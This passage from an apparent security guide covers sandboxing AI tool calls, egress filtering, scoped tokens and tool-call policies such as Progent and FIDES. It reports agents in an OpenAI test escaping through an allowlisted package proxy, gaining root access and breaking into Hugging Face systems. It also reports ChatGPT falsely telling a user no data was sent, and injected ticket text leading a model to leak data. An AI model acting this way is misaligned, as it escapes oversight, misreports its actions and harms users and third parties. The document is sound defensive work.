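The flaw had no CVE identifier when it became public, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), so an operator who tracked only CVEs would have missed it. AWS had advised customers to switch to VPC mode, which runs the interpreter in a private network that the customer configures, and to add a DNS firewall. Gebala claims in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that VPC mode also leaks DNS lookups. The source is a personal blog by the developer of an auditing tool, but AWS's advice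 to add a DNS firewall also suggests that VPC mode alone may not be enough.

The other leak was in ChatGPT. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) explains that the environment where ChatGPT runs Python blocked ordinary internet connections but still resolved domain names. A single malicious prompt could use these lookups to leak the user's messages and files. In a demonstration, the researchers uploaded laboratory results to a customised "personal doctor" version of ChatGPT, and their server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. No warning appeared, and when the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not.

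OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the problem internally, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the leak maliciously.

To prevent such leaks, the operator can give the sandbox no DNS access. If a tool needs a few websites, it can pass their names to a proxy that looks up only approved ones. Software that must resolve names itself will then fail, and as AWS found, a platform's own features may depend on DNS.

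Operators can also open this path by accident. On Vercel, a policy that lists allowed address ranges but no domains leaves DNS unrestricted, even if all the ranges are private. An operator who permits one internal machine by its address therefore also gives the sandbox a route to the internet through DNS.

### Send permitted traffic through a proxy

A filtering proxy makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. The firewall lets the sandbox connect only to the proxy, which compares each requested hostname with an allowlist. Cloudflare (2026) added such a filter to its hosted sandboxes in April. Once an operator lists any allowed hosts, the filter refuses all others.

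Most web traffic uses an encryption protocol called TLS, so a filter can't normally read the requests. But it can read the hostname that a program sends unencrypted at the start of a connection. Vercel's firewall normally checks this name and forwards the rest of the traffic unread.

However, a program can state an approved hostname and then request a different one in the encrypted part of the connection, a technique known as domain fronting. If the same hosting company serves both sites, it may deliver the request to the second. Vercel acknowledges this limit and suggests allowing only hostnames whose servers host nothing else.

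Alternatively, the proxy can decrypt the traffic, check the whole request and encrypt it again. This lets it apply more precise rules, such as letting a tool read from a service but not upload to it. This works only if programs in the sandbox trust certificates that the proxy issues. Cloudflare and Vercel both create a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, which limits the damage if an attacker steals one of the keys.

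When the proxy decrypts traffic, programs with their own list of trusted certificates stop working until someone reconfigures them. Decryption also exposes every password and document to the proxy in plain text, which makes the proxy a valuable target.

Path rules can also be misleading. In Vercel's firewall, a rule for certain paths applies only to matching requests, and all other requests to that domain go through unchanged. To block those, the operator has to add a final rule that rejects them.

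The proxy's own code may be faulty too. Docker Sandboxes uses a proxy on the host to add credentials to outgoing requests. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw, CVE-2026-136998, through which a change to a third-party add-on could send those credentials to destinations the developer had not approved. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 in November 2026.

### Handle redirects

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the client to another address. If the filter checks only the first address, an approved website can redirect the client to an internal address. The filter therefore needs to check every redirect as it would a new request.

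When a sandboxed program follows a redirect itself, its next request also goes through the proxy and gets those checks. The risk is greater with a component that fetches addresses for others. For example, vLLM's serving process runs outside the tool's sandbox and downloads images and recordings whose addresses appear in a request. The `--allowed-media-domains` option limits the sites it can contact, and setting `VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS` to 0 prevents a redirect from sending it to a site that isn't on the list.

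Refusing redirects breaks some legitimate downloads, since many sites store their files on a separate host. The operator can review that host and add it to the list. The support company does not need media addresses, so its chat application can leave them out of the requests it builds.

### Log refusals

The firewall, the DNS filter and the proxy should record every connection they refuse, with the time, the sandbox and the destination. These records may reveal an attack while the attacker is still looking for a way out.

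A log of refused connections is more useful when the tool rarely uses the network. The refund interpreter should never open a connection, so even one refusal is worth investigating. It might come from a package that reports usage statistics, or from an injected instruction. A tool that browses the web may produce so many harmless refusals that nobody reads them. The logs can also contain whatever the code was trying to send, so the company should restrict who can see them.

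### Why an allowlist is a reachability problem

A service on a sandbox's allowlist runs software that may have flaws, and it has network connections of its own. If code in the sandbox can make the service act for it, through server-side request forgery (SSRF) or by taking it over, the code can reach whatever the service can. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that operators overlook this risk when they judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it, as they usually do.

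Suppose the support company later lets staff install extra Python packages in the interpreter. It sets up a package proxy, an internal server that downloads packages from a public registry and keeps copies. The same network contains an internal API that issues refunds.

We can draw this as a graph with four nodes: the sandbox, the package proxy, the internal API and the internet. An arrow from one node to another means the first can open a connection to the second. In the worst case, the sandbox can reach every node we can get to by following arrows from it, either directly or through other nodes.

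| Connection | Before | Proxy restricted | Proxy filled in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox → package proxy** | Open | Open | Open |
| **Sandbox → internal API** | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Sandbox → internet** | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Package proxy → internal API** | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| **Package proxy → internet** | Open | Package registry only | Blocked |
| **Sandbox's worst-case reach** | Proxy, internal API and the whole internet | Proxy and package registry | Proxy only |

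The sandbox's own rules are the same in all three columns and permit one destination. Before the restriction, that destination could let an attacker reach the refund API and the whole internet. If the API can connect to a payment system, the attacker may reach that as well.

Restricting the proxy to the registry removes most of this reach without inconveniencing staff. Some risk remains because many public registries let anyone, including an attacker, publish a package. The company can remove the last connection by having a separate trusted job download reviewed packages and copy them to the proxy. Staff would then wait for any package that isn't already there.

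GitLab also recommends blocking the parts of a package proxy that ordinary clients never use, such as its administration pages, and treating the proxy as if it were exposed to the internet. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers and repeated requests for packages that don't exist.

### The package proxy in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents used an allowlisted package proxy to get out of an OpenAI test environment. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models ran as agents in containers without direct internet access. They could install software through an internal copy of JFrog Artifactory, a package proxy, without contacting public registries.

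Agents had already been misusing this proxy for weeks. By 26 May, some had made it fetch outside addresses through an SSRF flaw. In late June, others gained administrator rights over it, and on 4 July heavy use by agents made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, removed a credential that the agents had shared, and blocked the vulnerable routes. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed. On 8 July, agents succeeded by using another, previously unknown flaw.

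The next day, an agent gained root access to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the package proxy. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to their tests.

Blocking known routes was not enough, because the agents found a new one within days. If OpenAI had limited the proxy's own connections to a few registries, the agents could have reached only those registries through it.

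Even a short list of allowed sites can give too much access if it includes a site that runs its users' programs. In a separate training run in May, another OpenAI service gave agents filtered web access. The agents used that access to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face, then sent a Google search through the relay. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack. Agents also left messages for each other on the package proxy, which they could do without internet access.

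OpenAI had warnings before the escape. Its monitoring detected a scan of its internal network on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. The three failed requests on 6 July, two days before the escape, were another warning sign.

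OpenAI concluded that blocking a sandbox's direct internet access is not enough when the sandbox can reach shared services that offer "transitive paths" out. It removed Artifactory from this environment. For high-risk code, it is also adding two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. For this code, it is also preventing sandboxed jobs and compromised services from changing their own limits.

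Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that giving the agents access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says it gave them access because some jobs needed to install packages. Both may be right, since an operator can often install the packages before the untrusted code starts.

Few operators will run models with these abilities and so few safeguards, but a human attacker who gets code into a sandbox through prompt injection could look for the same path. Operators who use Artifactory should install version 7.161.15 or later. According to Willison (2026), the release notes for 7.161.15 list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI.

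### A filtering flaw in Vercel Sandbox

In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox through which an approved server could also leak data without an attacker taking it over (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). Code in the sandbox sends the approved server a specially made certificate, which can cause that server to contact one the attacker controls and pass on data from the sandbox. The firewall allows this because the sandbox never connects to the attacker's server directly.

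AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel told his team it needed time to find a fix and did not yet know how the fix would work. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so this account of its response comes only from AIR. AIR found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw but could not rule it out.

Two months earlier, Vercel had offered $1 million in rewards to researchers who could break out of its sandbox, including by defeating the firewall, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. The contest lasted two weeks. Hoffman said the flaw appeared to have existed for a long time.

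Until Vercel releases a fix, operators can protect sensitive jobs by blocking all outbound traffic, which leaves no approved server to misuse. If a job needs a connection, decrypting its traffic at the proxy might help, because the proxy opens its own connection to the server and may not forward the certificate, but operators should test this first. The support company's interpreter has no approved servers, so this kind of flaw would not expose its spreadsheets.

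## Giving tools access to data without giving away credentials

The support company's ticket lookup needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives access to a service. Network rules limit which machines the lookup can connect to. Once it connects to the ticket database, the credential's permissions determine which records it can read or change.

### One account that can read every ticket

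The simplest design uses a service account, a database login that belongs to a program rather than a person. The lookup tool sends the same password with every call, so the database can't distinguish one employee's requests from another's.

This makes the lookup a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. An employee can read another team's tickets by asking the model about them, and a customer can try the same through prompt injection.

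The company can replace the shared password with a token that limits access by user, operation, record and time. The table below shows how many tickets are accessible as the company adds each limit. In this example, the database holds 60,000 tickets, divided equally among ten teams, and staff may read and edit only their own team's tickets. An employee is working on ticket T-48213, whose author has submitted four tickets in total.

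| Design | Tickets it can read | Tickets it can change | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One service account with full access** | 60,000 | 60,000 | Until someone changes the password |
| **Token for this employee** | 6,000 | 6,000 | Eight hours |
| **The same, for reading only** | 6,000 | None | Eight hours |
| **The same, for this customer's tickets only** | 4 | None | Eight hours |
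| **The same, expiring after ten minutes** | 4 | None | Ten minutes |

The limit on records makes the biggest difference. If T-48213 contains an injected instruction, the model can still follow it, but it can reach only the tickets of the customer who wrote the instruction. The attacker might see internal notes staff have added to those tickets, but no other customer's data.

The time limit matters most if someone steals tokens. Suppose the employee helps 30 customers a day, each with four tickets. With eight-hour tokens, a thief who copied all of them at the end of the day could read up to 120 tickets, whereas most ten-minute tokens would already have expired.

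The chat application must choose the set of records, based on the ticket the employee opened, because an injected instruction could influence the choice if the model made it. An employee who wants to compare complaints from several customers will need a wider token than this narrow one.

### Exchanging an employee's token for a narrower one

Many services issue such tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without learning their password. An authorization server checks who the person is and issues the tokens. An extension called token exchange lets a program swap one token for another that works at a different service.

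We assume that the support company's chat application runs the tool loop and acts as the tool broker.

1. When an employee logs in, the authorization server gives the chat application a token that identifies the employee.
2. The employee opens T-48213, and the chat application records which customer the conversation concerns.
3. The model writes a call to the ticket lookup. The chat application sends the employee's token to the authorization server and requests a new one for reading this customer's four tickets.
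4. The authorization server checks that the employee's team handles this customer, then signs the new token. The token identifies the employee, the chat application, the service that should accept it, the permitted tickets and the expiry time.
5. The chat application sends the call and the new token to the lookup. The token never enters the prompt, so the model cannot reveal it.
6. The lookup checks the signature, the intended service, the expiry time and the ticket number before it reads the database.

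A token's audience is the service that should accept it. Any other service that receives the lookup's token should refuse it because the audience is wrong. If every service performs this check, an attacker who steals a token from one service cannot use it at another.

OAuth describes permissions as scopes, such as "tickets:read". A scope like this names an operation but not the tickets it covers, so the company has to add the list of tickets. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

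The lookup may still connect to the database through an account that can read all 60,000 tickets. If so, the token protects against misdirected calls but not against an attacker who takes over the lookup, because the attacker can skip the lookup's checks. To protect against such an attacker too, the company needs the database, or a small separate service in front of it, to enforce the limits.

### Why MCP forbids passing tokens through

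Suppose the ticket lookup is an MCP server, and staff also want it to show whether a refund has gone through, which is recorded in the company's billing service. The easiest solution is for the lookup to forward the token it received and for the billing service to accept it. This is called token passthrough.

Under the current MCP specification, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), servers may accept only tokens that are valid for their own resources and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". If the lookup needs the billing service, the server must use a separate token from that service's authorization server, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains.

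The ban prevents several problems. If the billing service accepted the lookup's token, anyone who held it could contact billing directly and bypass any checks or rate limits in the lookup. Billing's logs might attribute requests to the wrong program, which would make incidents harder to investigate. An attacker who took over one service could also reuse the tokens it received at every other service that accepted them. If the lookup forwarded tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token could use it to extract data.

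To make the separation work, an MCP client must name the server it wants to use in the `resource` field of every token request. The authorization server should then limit the token to that server, but some authorization servers don't support the field. Clients must send it anyway, so a client may be unable to determine whether its token is limited. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) proposes that the authorization server confirm in its reply which server the token is for.

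Authorization is optional in MCP, so an operator can't assume that a server follows these rules. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that developers still often leave out both the `resource` field and the audience check. Operators can test for the audience check by sending a server a valid token issued for another service. The server should refuse the token.

The ban has also been difficult to follow. *MCPs identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* (peteski22, 2025) criticizes the June 2025 revision for forbidding passthrough without providing a standard way for servers to log in to other services. The July 2026 revision says that an MCP server may act as an OAuth client of the other service, which leaves much of the design to the developer. Glama's *ADR-005*, a copy of a design record for a tool server that connects to the file-sharing program Nextcloud,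 records one project's decision to remove passthrough entirely, check each token's audience and use token exchange where necessary.

A server that complies with the ban on passing tokens through can still be a confused deputy. If the ticket lookup connects to billing through one powerful service account, any employee can use it to read every refund. The company also needs to limit the second token, which the lookup uses for billing, to the employee's own permissions.

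MCP servers can also become confused deputies while a user is granting access. Some connect many clients to an outside service under a single identity. After a user approves that identity once, the outside service may store the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its approval screen, so the attacker's client gets access that the user never approved. The specification therefore requires such servers to get the user's consent for each new client.

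### Rights that outlast the task

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) client that lacks a permission can request a broader token while it is working. Under the protocol, the client should request its earlier scopes again along with the new one so that it doesn't lose them. This avoids repeated approval screens but causes permissions to accumulate during a session.

FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* points out that a stolen token works until it expires, even if the user logs out, so a 24-hour token is much more useful to a thief than a five-minute one. This applies when services check only a token's signature and expiry time. If a service instead looks up each token in a central table, the operator can revoke a token immediately by deleting its entry.

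*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines this problem in coding agents, which edit and test software. It presents PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools and gives the model temporary rights for parts of a task. Before the task starts, someone writes a contract that specifies which files the agent can use immediately, which it can request later, which events end a temporary right, and which actions are never allowed.

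In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests. When it needs a second source file, it requests access, and PORTICO checks whether the contract allows it. If so, PORTICO creates handles for reading and editing that file. These handles are capabilities in the security sense, valid only for this task and this period of access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the model's list of options and rejects any later attempt to use them.

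The event that ends access must come from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO started itself or a person's approval. PORTICO ignores the model's claims that it has finished with the file or still needs it.

Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same points but never revoked them. The main tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B.

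| Test | PORTICO | Same rights, never revoked |
|---|---|---|
| **Rereading a file after access should have ended** | Allowed in 0 of 10 runs | Allowed in 10 of 10 |
| **Writing to a file through an old handle, in a fixed script** | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| **Changing files, changing version-control data or contacting a network host, with a live model** | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| **Completing tasks in additional tests on real software projects** | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

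The first three rows mostly confirm that PORTICO works as designed, since a system that never revokes rights will accept old handles. They don't show how often an attacker would exploit an old handle, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that they do. The last row shows the downside of PORTICO. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no trusted way to regain it, and in some runs the model did not ask again.

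PORTICO also prevented more violations than ordinary restrictions did. In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden files, agents with full access broke the contract in every run. A fixed allowlist reduced this to 82% of runs and a basic sandbox to 86%, while PORTICO had no violations. However, the same contract was used to control PORTICO and to define what counted as a violation, so this result depends on somebody writing a good contract. The paper does not measure how long that takes.

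On 37 other coding tasks, each repeated five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs (87%), compared with 180 (97%) for the allowlist. A version of PORTICO that could not grant extra rights completed only 21%, so temporary rights allowed most of the runs blocked by the narrow starting set to finish.

It is less clear whether hiding unavailable options from the model helps. In one set of tests, the model made 67 forbidden requests under PORTICO and 84 when the rules were the same but more options were visible. In another set, it made 48 under PORTICO and 39 with more options visible. The system blocked the requests in every case, so an operator should first make sure that the system checks each right immediately before the action.

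The support company could apply this idea by giving the lookup a handle for the customer's four tickets and revoking it when the employee closes T-48213 in the chat application. Any ticket text the model has already read stays in the conversation after revocation, so the company should start a new conversation for the next customer.

### Keys in environment variables

Narrow tokens require a service that can issue them, but many outside services offer only a long-lived API key. Operators often put these keys in environment variables. Under the Model Context Protocol, STDIO tool servers should also get their credentials from the environment.

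This can spread keys further than the operator intended. When vLLM runs across several machines using its RayExecutorV2 component, a main process, called the driver, starts worker processes on the other machines. The workers need many of the driver's settings, and sometimes a token for downloading a restricted model. vLLM therefore copies every environment variable from the driver to the workers, except for a few that are specific to each machine and any the operator has excluded. Workers keep their own values for variables they already have.

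If the company adds a key for its billing service to the driver's environment, vLLM will copy the key to every worker, where other programs under the same user account may be able to read it.

vLLM does not treat this as a broken boundary, because it considers the whole Ray cluster a single trust domain, as mentioned earlier. Ray already lets anyone who can connect to a cluster run any code on any of its machines, so vLLM argues that holding back some variables would not create a meaningful barrier. This is reasonable if all the machines run only vLLM. It is dangerous if an operator has given the driver extra credentials on the assumption that the workers are less trusted.

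An operator can exclude variables by listing them in `ray_non_carry_over_env_vars.json`, in vLLM's configuration directory. This is a denylist, so vLLM will copy any new key that isn't on the list. It is safer to keep keys out of the driver's environment, for example with a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials and supplies them when needed. vLLM also suggests running the driver and workers under different user accounts, hiding each process's details from other processes, and keeping the cluster on an isolated network. The billing key should go to the tool that uses it, which should run outside the cluster.

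### Adding keys outside the sandbox

Code in a sandbox sometimes needs a service that requires a key. The support company's interpreter currently has no network access, but staff may later want it to convert refunds into other currencies using a paid exchange-rate service. If the company put the key in the sandbox, any code the model wrote could read it.

Anthropic recommends running a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the key. For the exchange-rate service, this would work as follows:

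1. Code in the sandbox sends a request for today's euro rate, without a key.
2. The request goes through a socket to the proxy, which is the sandbox's only connection to the outside.
3. The proxy checks the destination, the type of request and the path against an allowlist.
4. If the request is allowed, the proxy removes any credentials that the code supplied, adds the company's key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
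5. The proxy records the request and returns the answer to the sandbox.

The proxy must check the destination before it adds the key, or it could send the key to an attacker. The flaw in Docker Sandboxes described earlier caused this kind of leak. The proxy should also remove any credentials supplied by the code. Otherwise, code in the sandbox could use an attacker's key to upload the company's spreadsheets to the attacker's account on an approved storage service.

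The proxy has to read and change a request to add a key, so it must decrypt any encrypted traffic, which raises the certificate problems covered in the previous section. Some programs also ignore the usual proxy settings, as the built-in `fetch()` function in Node.js does by default. If the sandbox can connect only through the proxy, these programs fail instead of bypassing it.

Anthropic also describes a simpler arrangement, in which the operator provides a custom tool. The model calls a tool such as "get exchange rate", and a service outside the sandbox makes the whole request. This avoids decrypting traffic, and the tool can accept just a currency and a date. The operator has to write a tool for each service, but this is the better choice for a company that needs only one service.

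Either arrangement is pointless if the sandbox also contains the key in a file. Project folders often contain `.env` files with passwords, and home folders may hold cloud keys, package registry tokens and private keys. Mounting a folder as read-only doesn't help, because reading a key is enough to steal it.

### Harmful use of a permitted request

A credential proxy keeps the key secret, but code in the sandbox can still use whatever access the key provides. Suppose the company lets the interpreter issue refunds through the proxy. A customer's ticket contains an injected instruction, and the model writes a request to refund an order the customer has already received. The request goes to an approved address in the correct format, so the proxy adds the key and the refund goes through.

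Similarly, Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist. For instance, if the proxy lets the interpreter post replies to tickets, the model could put one customer's details in a reply to another customer. This requires no stolen credential, and the reply would look ordinary in the proxy's log.

Narrower credentials reduce the damage. The company could use a billing key that can't issue refunds above a certain amount, or a token that can post replies only to the ticket the employee has open. But staff need to issue some refunds, so a small refund to the wrong person would still go through. To stop it, the broker would have to check the refund against the customer's order, or an employee would have to approve it.

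## Deciding which tool calls to allow

Sandboxes and narrow tokens can't stop a harmful call that the tool has permission to make, such as the injected refund in the previous section, but the tool broker can still refuse it. Schema validation has already shown that the call has the right form, so the broker has to decide whether it should run in this conversation.

To compare the ways of deciding, suppose the support company adds a third tool, send_email. An employee opens ticket T-48213 and asks the model to summarise it and email the summary to her team leader, whose address she types. In the ticket, a customer asks whether a message he received is genuine and pastes it in. The message came from a scammer and contains text telling any AI system to send the customer's details to an outside address. The model follows this text and, besides the call the employee asked for, writes a second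 send_email call to the outside address.

The employee's token limits the model to this customer's tickets, but those contain his home address and refund history.

### Lists of permitted tools

The simplest check compares the tool's name with a list of allowed tools. vLLM keeps such a list for its demonstration tools in the `VLLM_GPT_OSS_SYSTEM_TOOL_MCP_LABELS` setting, which accepts three labels: container, code_interpreter and web_search_preview. If the operator leaves the setting empty, vLLM refuses every built-in tool that a client requests through the "mcp" tool type. The setting doesn't cover the operator's own tools, so the company needs a separate list in its broker for the ticket lookup and send_email.

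A list of allowed tools can be much shorter for one task than for the whole service, where it has to include every tool that any employee might need. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, includes a defence called the tool filter, in which a model reads the user's request and picks the necessary tools before any outside text enters the prompt. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and workplace-chat settings, and it hides attackers' instructions in the results that tools return.

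Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested the tool filter with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in 4.2% of runs with the filter, compared with 25.2% without a defence. The filter sometimes removed a tool that the task needed, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.0% to 72.4%.

The filter would not help with T-48213. The employee asked for an email, so send_email is on the list, and the scammer's call uses the same tool. If she had asked only for a summary, the filter would probably have removed send_email and stopped the leak.

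### Limits on arguments

The broker can also check the arguments. If it allows send_email only for addresses at the company's domain, it will refuse the scammer's address. Similar rules can set a maximum refund, restrict a file tool to one folder, or limit a conversation to five emails.

Removing the recipient argument would be even safer. The company could replace send_email with a tool called email_team_leader, which accepts only a message. The broker would look up the address in the staff directory, so the model could not choose the recipient.

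These rules become harder to write as the job expands to include more tasks. Once staff want to email customers, the company can no longer restrict recipients to its own domain. The broker could take the address from the customer's account record, but then an employee could not write to a courier about a lost parcel. The company could make exceptions for such cases, but each one would give an attacker more options.

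Rules about tool-call arguments can also catch ordinary mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues wrote rules for τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with no attacker. One rule blocked bookings of checked bags that the customer had not requested. When the system blocked a call, it told the agent why, and the agent could try again. Averaged over three models, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on both. The median check took less than a millisecond.

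### Asking a person

When a rule can't determine whether to allow a call, the broker can hold it and ask the employee. She knows what she wanted, which no rule can fully capture. If she sees that the model is about to send a customer's home address to a stranger, she will probably refuse.

The broker should build the approval screen from the structured call, because a description written by the model could repeat the scammer's excuse. The screen should show the full recipient address and the whole message. The approval should cover only that exact call, so any change to the recipient or the message requires a new approval.

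*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) provides some evidence that human approval helps. The system writes a policy for each task and asks for approval before widening it. When a person reviewed the first policy and every request to widen it, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded. However, the evaluation assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never give a payment tool unrestricted access and would always reject a malicious address. It therefore doesn't show how a busy support employee would behave.

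The main objection to approval prompts is that people start to approve by habit. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn that these prompts can lead to "confirmation fatigue" and social engineering, but they mention these risks in passing and did not measure them.

As a rough example, suppose an employee helps 30 customers a day, the model makes two tool calls for each, and she has to approve every call. She will see 60 prompts a day. If one call in 1,000 is malicious, she will see one about every 17 working days, after approving about 1,000 harmless ones. By then, she probably won't be reading each prompt closely.

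If the broker requires approval only for emails to addresses that are in neither the company's records nor the employee's request, the employee might see one prompt a day, and each would be unusual enough to deserve attention. The company should also plan for employees who approve everything by using other checks to limit what an approval can allow. For example, the broker could block emails that send full customer records outside the company, even with approval.

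### A policy for each task: Progent

Progent automates the writing of narrow rules. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes a policy. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments.
2. Before each call, ordinary code applies the policy. It checks the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and refuses a call that matches neither. The agent receives an error message and can continue with the task.
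3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so an attacker's text in the result can't influence this decision.
4. If an update might be needed, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If there is none, Progent applies the update automatically. If there is one, the update needs approval.

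An automatic update from policy P to P′ must not allow any call that P forbids. Formally, A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement".

For the employee's request, the first policy would allow the lookup only for T-48213 and send_email only to her team leader. The scammer's call would match no rule, so Progent would block it, but the model could still send the legitimate summary. The scammer's text might also lead the model to add the outside address to the policy in step 4. The solver would detect that this change permits a new call, and the change would not take effect without approval.

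The guarantee holds only if the user's request is honest, the first policy is suitably narrow, and whoever approves wider policies judges them correctly. If the employee had written "send this to whoever needs it", the first policy would have to allow many recipients. Progent doesn't cover harm done within the permitted calls or through the model's written answers. If the model put another customer's details in the summary for the team leader, the call would still satisfy the policy.

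Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. They approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user.

| | No defence | Progent, approving every expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack success, AgentDojo** | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| **Attack success, Agent Security Bench** | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Task success stayed close to the undefended level on both AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, a second benchmark with ten kinds of agent. The first policy, without updates, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from reading the request before any untrusted text arrived. Only 6% of updates needed approval. Attacks written to manipulate the policy updates raised the attack success rate only slightly. The paper reports no figures for delay or token use, although writing and updating policies requires extra model calls.

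*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile text in a tool result could cause an update that relaxes the policy. The solver check in the current version addresses this, as long as somebody rejects the bad expansions. The paper also notes that policies are easy to get wrong. The solver check doesn't catch mistakes in the first policy, because it only compares each policy with the previous one.

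An independent test was much less favourable. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent to agents that work through a command shell and found no clear reduction in attacks. On three of the four models with task measurements, Progent also reduced task success by 64% to 75% relative to the undefended agent. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. Progent may have performed poorly because a shell command is a single string that can do almost anything, so a rule about arguments has little to check. The company's Python interpreter has the same problem.

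### Tracking where data came from: FIDES

Progent checks who will receive an email but does not track where the email's text came from. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along whenever a program copies or combines it.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

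FIDES can apply two policies before each tool call. The first allows an action with real consequences only if trusted data led to it. The second allows information to be sent only to recipients on that information's list of readers.

With an ordinary agent, the first policy would block too much, because once the model has read T-48213, everything it writes is untrusted, including the email the employee asked for. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the model that plans the work. It stores the ticket in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. A second, "quarantined" model with no access to tools reads the ticket and writes a summary into another variable. The planning model then calls send_email with the team leader's address and the name of that second variable, and ordinary code inserts the summary.

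In this arrangement, the scammer's text reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. The text could still ruin the summary, for example by making it blank or false. If the planning model opens the ticket variable itself, FIDES marks the conversation as untrusted and refuses all later emails, including the legitimate one. If the scammer's address somehow got into a call, the second policy would refuse the call because the scammer isn't on the ticket's list of readers.

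Some tasks depend on what the ticket says, such as opening a refund request only if the customer wants one. For these, the quarantined model can answer a yes-or-no question. Constrained decoding limits it to those two answers, and a "yes" can hardly convey an instruction to email a stranger, so an operator can let the planning model see the answer and still make tool calls.

FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls or how long they take. FIDES assumes that the user's request, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that someone has labelled the data correctly.

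On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies enabled. With the policies disabled, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planning model from opening untrusted variables and acting on them. The benchmark scored three attacks as successful even with the policies enabled, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and concluded that they were harmless or wrongly scored.

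Task success without an attack shows the price:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agent, no policies** | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| **Ordinary agent, with labels and policies** | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| **FIDES, with policies** | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered part of the loss in three of the four settings. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised success on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so some of this loss should shrink as models improve. Other failures will remain because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

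### Fixing the plan in advance: CaMeL

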